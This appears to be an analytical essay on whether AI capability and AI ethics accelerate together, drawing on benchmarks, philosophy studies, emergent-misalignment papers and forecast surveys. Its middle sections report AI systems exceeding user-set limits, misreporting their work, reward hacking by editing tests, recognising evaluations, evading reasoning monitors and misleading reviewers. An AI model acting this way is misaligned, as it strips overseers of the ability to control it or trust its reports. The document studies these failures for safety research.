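METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic says this length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This acceleration needn't be the start of an ever-faster loop, because spending on AI has also risen enormously over the same period.

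Anthropic's examples show no sign that doubling times keep getting shorter. Its best model managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. A revised version of METR's test gives about an hour for the middle model, which makes the growth 15-fold and then 12-fold. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the results might miss a recent speed-up because METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, but since then it has risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year.

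*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, offers a stricter test. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. Chan and colleagues, who draw on this work, say that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached that threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Nobody can directly observe whether AI has reached it, because companies keep buying more chips. To estimate this, economists would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, but companies don't publish these figures in enough detail.

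The experiments and company records conflict less than they seem to. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering but not judge what was worth doing, and OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's claim to produce several times as much per person is also compatible with models being developed less than twice as fast. If half the time it takes to develop a new model is people's work and the other half is waiting for experiments and training runs, making people 4 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.6 times as fast.

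The remaining disagreement is about how much human judgment matters. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If so, agents could speed up AI development a great deal even if they can't write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. But somebody still has to decide what to make larger and when to give up on it, and their agents did worst on those decisions.

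## Studies of ethical reasoning and conduct in people and AI models

The companies' figures measure skill at building AI, so they don't show whether ethics improves with it. The evidence on ethics comes from a separate, smaller group of studies. Philosophers have compared ethics professors with their colleagues and checked what students bought after an ethics class. AI researchers have tested how models reason about moral problems, how training changes their conduct, and whether one model can correct another's faults.

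### Ethics professors and their colleagues

If reasoning about ethics makes people behave better, professional ethicists should behave better than their peers. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, organ donation, charitable giving, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, and could check some of the answers against the professors' actual behavior.

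The ethicists held somewhat stricter views than the others, but they did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any issue, according to Schwitzgebel's (2011) summary in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. Eating meat is the clearest example. About 60% of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those professors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

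People don't always report their own conduct accurately, so Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Ethicists' and Nonethicists' Responsiveness to Student E-mails*, sent ethicists and other professors three messages that seemed to come from students. More than four-fifths of each group had said that not consistently answering such messages was morally bad. The ethicists were no more likely to answer than the other professors, as Miller (2013) reports in *Ethicists' behavior not more moral, study finds*. Ignoring an e-mail is a minor wrong, and ethicists might still behave better when more is at stake, but nobody has found a way to test that on a few hundred professors.

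Philipp Schönegger and a colleague later put similar questions to 417 German-speaking professors, in a survey described in Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019). They mostly found the same pattern, except that the ethicists disapproved of eating meat more than their colleagues did and also reported eating less of it.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see their results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The challenge is serious but not decisive, because ethicists chose their field rather than being randomly assigned to it. If people who find it hard to behave well are more likely to take up ethics, years of study could have improved their behaviour and still left it only average.

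### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) avoided this problem with a controlled experiment, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Singer explained in The Jordan Times that the team used campus dining cards to see what the students bought before and after.

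Meat's share of purchases fell from 52% to 45% among students who studied the ethics of meat, and stayed at 52% among those who studied charity. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* also reports no sign of a rebound in the two months of data. The first group therefore bought about one in seven fewer meat meals. Perhaps one meat-eater in seven gave up meat, or perhaps everyone cut down a little.

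In a follow-up by the same team, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, all 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw footage from factory farms. Meat purchases fell again, but according to Faunalytics' summary, purchase records covered only 113 students. The students could also pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Nobody did in some discussion groups, but 81% did in one. The teaching assistants suspected social pressure, so some of the effect may have come from classmates rather than the argument.

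A class can change students' behavior even if a career in ethics leaves professors behaving much like their colleagues. The students considered one argument about one habit, and a vegetarian dish was probably easy to get at the same counter. The professors' results cover many kinds of conduct, most of which have little to do with their research. For example, an expert on the foundations of human rights may never have thought hard about how to handle e-mail.

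The students were also new to the subject. If the first hour of argument persuades some people and the next thousand hours persuade hardly anyone, ethicists will behave much like other educated people who have had that first hour. The German-speaking ethicists fit this explanation fairly well, since people can act on an argument about meat at their next meal. Schwitzgebel doesn't treat the class as typical, and told UC Riverside (2020) that some evidence suggests ethics teaching usually has little effect on real-world choices.

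Ethics could grow in a loop only if each improvement led to another. Nobody has shown that the students who bought less meat after a class went on to reason better about other moral questions, or that a second class would have changed them as much as the first.

### Moral reasoning in AI models

If ethical judgment rises with intelligence, models that are better at mathematics and programming should also be better at moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this with 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

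Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the marking scheme, which lists at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. A typical criterion requires the reasoning to mention someone the decision affects. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for critically important to −3 for critically harmful. A language model then checks the reasoning each tested model produced before its answer against the criteria. When human experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, both sides scored about the same, so the test rewards thorough reasoning whichever conclusion it supports.

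*MoReBench* scores correlated only weakly with results on four other tests, which covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and popularity with users. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. On average, the models avoided harmful recommendations about four-fifths of the time but met fewer than half the criteria for weighing one consideration against another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was well known for its results in mathematics and programming competitions, met the fewest of these criteria, at 27%.

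These results are weak evidence against the idea that all kinds of reasoning improve together. The test covered only 14 models, so chance could hide a true correlation of about 0.5. The results also date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

The effect of model size depends on the scoring method. *MoReBench* tested five model families at more than one size, and the largest model did not score highest in any of them. Smaller models tend to write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a grading criterion. After a correction for length, the largest model scores highest in four of the five families. For example, a model that scored 60 with 3,000 characters of reasoning would get 20 points per thousand characters, while one that scored 45 with 1,500 characters would get 30. Neither method is obviously right, since good advice should be both thorough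 and concise. For commercial models, the graders usually saw only a summary of the reasoning, so the measured length may depend on whatever wrote the summary.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

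A high rating for correctness only means that readers thought the advice was correct. They may prefer advice that is well written or that agrees with what they already believed. Victorian parents, for example, might have rated advice to cane children as correct. More raters wouldn't help if most of them shared the mistake. AI companies also train their models partly on human approval, so a model could learn to please its readers without learning anything about ethics.

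### Narrow training and broad misconduct

A model can reason well about an ethical dilemma and still behave badly when given a task. The most striking evidence about conduct is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers to questions about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked it about other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers didn't do this. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misconduct than training on absurd ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model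 for producing its own bad answers instead of supplying them.

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for patterns of activity that had grown stronger during the training. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", had an especially large effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their conduct. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Apparently a model that learns to give bad advice also picks up some other traits of the people who give bad advice in the text it has read.

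Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure computer code, which made it misaligned, then removed the misalignment completely by training it on 200 harmless examples. That few examples can hardly have taught the model right from wrong, so it probably knew the difference all along. If so, its conduct changed while its moral knowledge stayed much the same, as externalists about moral motivation would expect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

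This matters for an intelligence explosion because ordinary training for capability can have a similar effect. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing it, for example by changing the tests that check their code. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly at about the point where models learned to hack, and didn't rise in runs where they never learned. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in an experiment with reward hacking on real programming tasks, where models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. A laboratory that pushed hard for capability with flawed rewards could therefore make its models better at their work but worse behaved.

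The same experiments are also somewhat reassuring. If different kinds of conduct are linked, a narrow lesson in good conduct might improve a model's behavior more broadly, just as a narrow lesson in bad conduct can worsen it. The 200 harmless examples suggest that it can. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that hacked also behaved about as well as non-hackers if their training instructions described hacking as acceptable. They then learned little from the hacking about what sort of character they were. But this precaution has to be taken during training, by engineers who know that hacking is likely.

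### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

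Part of this may come from a conflict between two good qualities, persistence and respect for limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task, and a persistent agent is more likely to bypass a restriction it should have respected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. That could explain why the model exceeded its authority, but it hardly explains why the model misreported its work afterwards. The news reports give no figures, so it's hard to say how much worse the model was.

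One model that was more capable but behaved worse than its predecessor doesn't establish that conduct declines as capability grows. That predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also more likely to respect restrictions and stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that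 read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He has a point, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Greater capability can make a model's conduct harder to measure, even if the conduct hasn't changed.

### AI researchers that improve other models' conduct

OpenAI's engineers had to decide what was wrong with GPT-6.1 and how to fix it. If AI systems could do this work themselves, the same kind of loop that produces more capable models might also produce better-behaved ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the closest test of this so far.

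They chose ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the literature. In each round, an agent

1. read the survey and the results so far;
2. proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it;
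3. submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data;
4. trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

The score multiplied the results of three to five tests, so a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also used a test that the agents never saw, and an audit in which another model invented situations meant to provoke the fault. For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

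Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150.

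Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could test a method, see its score and try again. The agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, so some of it was luck. For three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero because it either failed to improve the test results or damaged the model's other abilities. The comparison is better evidence that rapid trial and error works on this problem than that the agents have better ideas.

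The check for damage to other abilities was also loose, since it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed it, though they all made the small models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the gains in conduct may therefore have come with losses in other abilities.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a loop between generations. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting version of Opus 4.8, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had improved the conduct of a more capable model, but it was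 working directly towards the audit score, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use.

But the experiment doesn't test whether a better-behaved model is better at improving its successor's ethics, which an ethical loop would require. Sonnet 5 may have succeeded through research skill alone. To find out, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one to behave well and one to behave somewhat badly, check that they were equally skilled, and give both the same faulty model to repair. They could then have the repaired models repair others, and see whether the difference in behavior between the two lines grew.

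Better conduct is most likely to matter through honesty. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, and in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer. Perfect honesty would have prevented all 39, but they made up only 2.4% of the attempts, and only one reached the top three for its fault. Better conduct therefore adds very little where a program can check the results.

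Honesty in AI agents could help much more where nobody can check their work, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that honest agents could fail there too. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and agents that try to do the right thing could still make systematic mistakes that neither they nor the humans notice. Both would then be confident in a model that was not safe.

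Chen and colleagues also worry about speed. They could try hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each fix would take much longer to judge. Work on capability usually gets quicker feedback, so automated research could improve both ethics and capability while ethics falls further behind every year.

### Ethical progress without a unit

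Chen and colleagues score each method in their experiment by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes. Like the share of moral questions answered correctly, this score can't exceed 100%. Other measures have no ceiling. Suppose successive models deceive users in 8%, 4% and 2% of tests. The share of honest results rises from 92% to 96% to 98%, which looks like slowing progress. For the same models, the number of honest results per deception rises from about 12 to 24 to 49, which looks like exponential growth.

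Even then, honesty is only one part of ethics. GPT-6.1 Astra was more diligent than its predecessor but less truthful about its work. Whether its conduct improved overall depends on how much diligence matters compared with truthfulness, which no experiment can settle and moral theories disagree about. *MoReBench* tested how well models reason within particular moral theories, using a separate set of 150 dilemmas. On average, the models met about 66% of the criteria for Kant's ethics but 57% for a theory based on self-interested bargaining. If a model improved on one and got worse on the other, philosophers would disagree about whether it had made progress.

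The people who write a test limit what it can detect. A model that noticed a moral consideration none of *MoReBench*'s 53 experts had thought of would get no credit for it, and might lose marks for following it instead of theirs. If machines developed a much better ethics than ours, their scores on tests like these would level off once they surpassed the people who wrote the tests.

If a new model lies less, respects privacy more and is just as helpful, almost everyone would agree that it behaves better. It is harder to agree on how much better. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, has a similar limit. It puts diamond at 10 and corundum at 9, although by some laboratory measures diamond is about four times as hard, so the scale can show which mineral is harder but not by how much. At best, people can now rank ethical judgments in the same way, and a ranking can't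 show whether ethics is growing exponentially, steadily or at a slowing rate.

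## Forecasts and expert surveys

A forecast that gives a date is easier to check than a claim about ethical progress. Nobody can yet check predictions about the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, but people have predicted dates for several kinds of explosion, and some of those dates have passed.

### The population forecast of 1960

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in *Science* in which world population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

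Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different. They can talk and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at growing food and curing disease, and its percentage growth rate may rise with its size. The equation was

dN/dt = aN<sup>1 + 1/k</sup>

where N is the number of people and a is a constant. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got a k of 0.99. The growth exponent p was therefore about 2.01, and each doubling took about half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example of machines that speed up their own chip research. With 100 years left, the curve gives 1.9 billion people. With 50 years left it gives 3.7 billion, and with 25 left 7.4 billion.

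The calculation put the date at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Von Foerster seems to have chosen the 13th as a joke, because it would be his 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.

| Middle of the year | Curve of 1960 (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
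| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The forecast looked accurate for more than thirty years. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to lag behind it around 1993. But Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994.

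The growth rate had started falling much earlier. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, soon after the paper came out, whereas the curve required it to keep rising, to 3% by 1994. By the mid-1970s population was growing more slowly than the curve, but it stayed above the curve for another twenty years. When Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in 1987, growth had been slowing for about two decades. Someone watching for an intelligence explosion could likewise miss a slowdown by looking at how capable AI is instead of how fast it is improving.

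The curve failed because the feedback loop broke. Technology kept improving, and more people than ever were working on it, but the gains no longer led to more people. Medicine, hygiene and better farming had raised growth by keeping more children alive, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, but as fewer children died, parents had fewer. Contraception and the move to cities also lowered the birth rate, which is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

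The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Tiroler Tageszeitung's news agency that the model matches the data from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century extraordinarily well. The economist Javier Birchenall also thinks the mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster mistook a temporary demographic change for a timeless law. The good fit didn't settle the date, however. The margin of 5.5 years assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, and *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with a k of 1.17 and a singularity around 2100.

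This is a good reason to distrust exact dates that come from extending a curve, but not to dismiss feedback loops. Population did grow faster and faster for centuries, and it slowed because people changed their behaviour, long before they ran out of room. People also decide how many chips to buy and whether to let machines run the research, so their choices could similarly break an AI feedback loop. Von Foerster wanted people to intervene in this way, and proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady, for instance by taxing families with more than two children.

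### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought it would probably be an enormous artificial neural network with many parts working at once. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in that century, but today's language models work roughly the way he described.

In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He based this forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline for "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it.

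Kurzweil forecasts that a machine will match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. In 2005 he extrapolated the falling price of computing, estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to imitate a brain, and allowed extra years for the software. He also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human by conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet requires hours of questioning, so it remains open, but 2029 looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2005.

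Kurzweil's date of 2045 is more arbitrary than von Foerster's. Von Foerster's equation gives a specific date, but an exponential curve has no special point, so Kurzweil had to choose a date himself. He chose the year in which new machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. If machine intelligence doubled every year, a threshold of a million times would have put the singularity in 2035.

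### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions that AI experts and superforecasters made in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

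The headline figure of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The panelists are also predicting what the panel will say. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most colleagues will refuse to call it AGI until 2045, should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of this distinction, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

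The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, forecasts a narrower milestone. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's original model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would require. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a better model and more evidence have moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. They had moved more before that. Two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic, according to FutureSearch.

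In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a fully general system. Each question lists specific tests that a single system must pass.

The largest survey series comes from the research project AI Impacts, which ran its latest edition in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation,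 the 50% date was 2098.

### The definitions behind the dates

| What has to happen | Who is forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes a simple Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an Atari game | Metaculus users | August 2028 |
| One system passes a long Turing test, a broad exam and a programming test, and assembles a model car | Metaculus users | October 2032 |
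| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers | 2042 |
| A commercial system outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Panel experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers | 2098 |

Changing the wording from "every task" to "every occupation" moved the median date 56 years later, more than the gap between 2028 and 2050. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. Both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will adopt. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of tests, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges.

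The word "every" in the panel's definition also makes the forecast dates later. A system that outperformed the best accountants, translators and programmers, but not the best psychotherapists, wouldn't qualify. The Automated Coder has to do well in only one occupation, so a forecaster could expect an Automated Coder in 2029 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

But that forecaster would be assuming that automated programming doesn't set off a fast intelligence explosion. If it did, machines would probably master the remaining occupations within a few years. The definitions allow a gap between the dates, and the size of the gap people expect depends partly on whether they believe in the explosion.

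Researchers disagree about AGI even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed, while 4% thought it impossible. The survey is small, but it suggests that researchers disagree about whether AGI exists now, as well as about its future.

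### Underestimates and overestimates

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that each edition of the survey used nearly the same questions, so comparing the medians shows how opinion has moved.

| Survey | Respondents analysed | Response rate | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
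| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Good forecasts should move later about as often as they move earlier, because anyone who could foresee a revision would already have made it. The forecast date for every task has moved earlier three times in a row, by 19 years in total. This suggests that researchers kept underestimating progress, though three revisions are few and the respondents changed each time.

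Forecasts of particular achievements give clearer evidence. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted how long a software task a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

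*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a version of one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Li and colleagues report that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, called the problem apparently settled but said that its evaluation would take time. If the solution holds up, it is consistent with the forecast, but an expert who spread the 60% evenly over fifteen years would have given only about a 5% chance of this happening so soon.

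Enthusiasts, by contrast, have predicted progress too soon. In the same year as Good's forecast, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event two years away in the scenario would take about three years.

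Experts have mostly erred by being too cautious about test scores and single achievements, while enthusiasts have mostly been too confident about machines that replace people altogether. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The experts' record of underestimating test scores is a reason to take earlier dates seriously, but it doesn't show that the company leaders are right, because a model can pass a test long before it can do a person's job.

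### What researchers think of the explosion argument

The AI Impacts surveys also describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and, in less than five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast. They ask how likely this argument is to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% of respondents called it likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance.

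The 2016 respondents also gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and a median 80% chance that it would within thirty years. The typical respondent therefore expected progress to speed up eventually, but not suddenly.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, who were asked for reasons as well as opinions. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves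 recursively, but 16 expressed some technical doubts about explosive growth.

Their doubts resembled those that economists and philosophers have raised. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One start-up founder thought an explosion would become more likely as models' abilities evened out, because a model that is bad at one necessary skill gets stuck there. This comes close to the claim that several faculties must improve together, although the founder's examples were mathematics and creative writing, not ethics.

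Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched sceptical arguments fail year after year. But neither group's opinion is a neutral reading of the evidence. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics face pressure in the other direction, and one PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

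The study can't show how common these views are, because the 25 researchers in it weren't a random sample, and ten of them came through professional contacts or recommendations. The wording also matters for the event horizon claim, because the definition of an intelligence explosion that Field and colleagues used included growth in capabilities "beyond our comprehension". A researcher who expected a self-sustaining loop with understandable results had no simple way to say so.

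One company researcher called the singularity "an event horizon" because they couldn't picture a world with something that improves itself so quickly. Another listed incomprehensibility as a milestone to watch for, reached when an AI tries its best to explain how it achieved something and fails, as someone might fail to explain a language model to a ten-year-old. The milestone is more useful than the metaphor because people could check whether it had been reached.

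### Whether disagreement points to an event horizon

Forecasters have estimated when an intelligence explosion, or the AI that might cause one, will arrive, but have said little about what would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest, asking experts how much AI will affect society by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that the effect would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. These figures estimate the size of the change but not its form, just as someone could have correctly predicted that farming would transform human life without foreseeing kings, taxes or writing.

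The spread of dates isn't in itself evidence that nobody can see ahead, because people also disagree about things that are partly predictable. Economists disagree about next year's inflation, for example, because they have different information and trust different models. Everyone who understands roulette, by contrast, agrees that each number has the same chance, but none of them can predict which will come up. If an event horizon hid the future from everybody equally, well-informed forecasters should all be about equally unsure.

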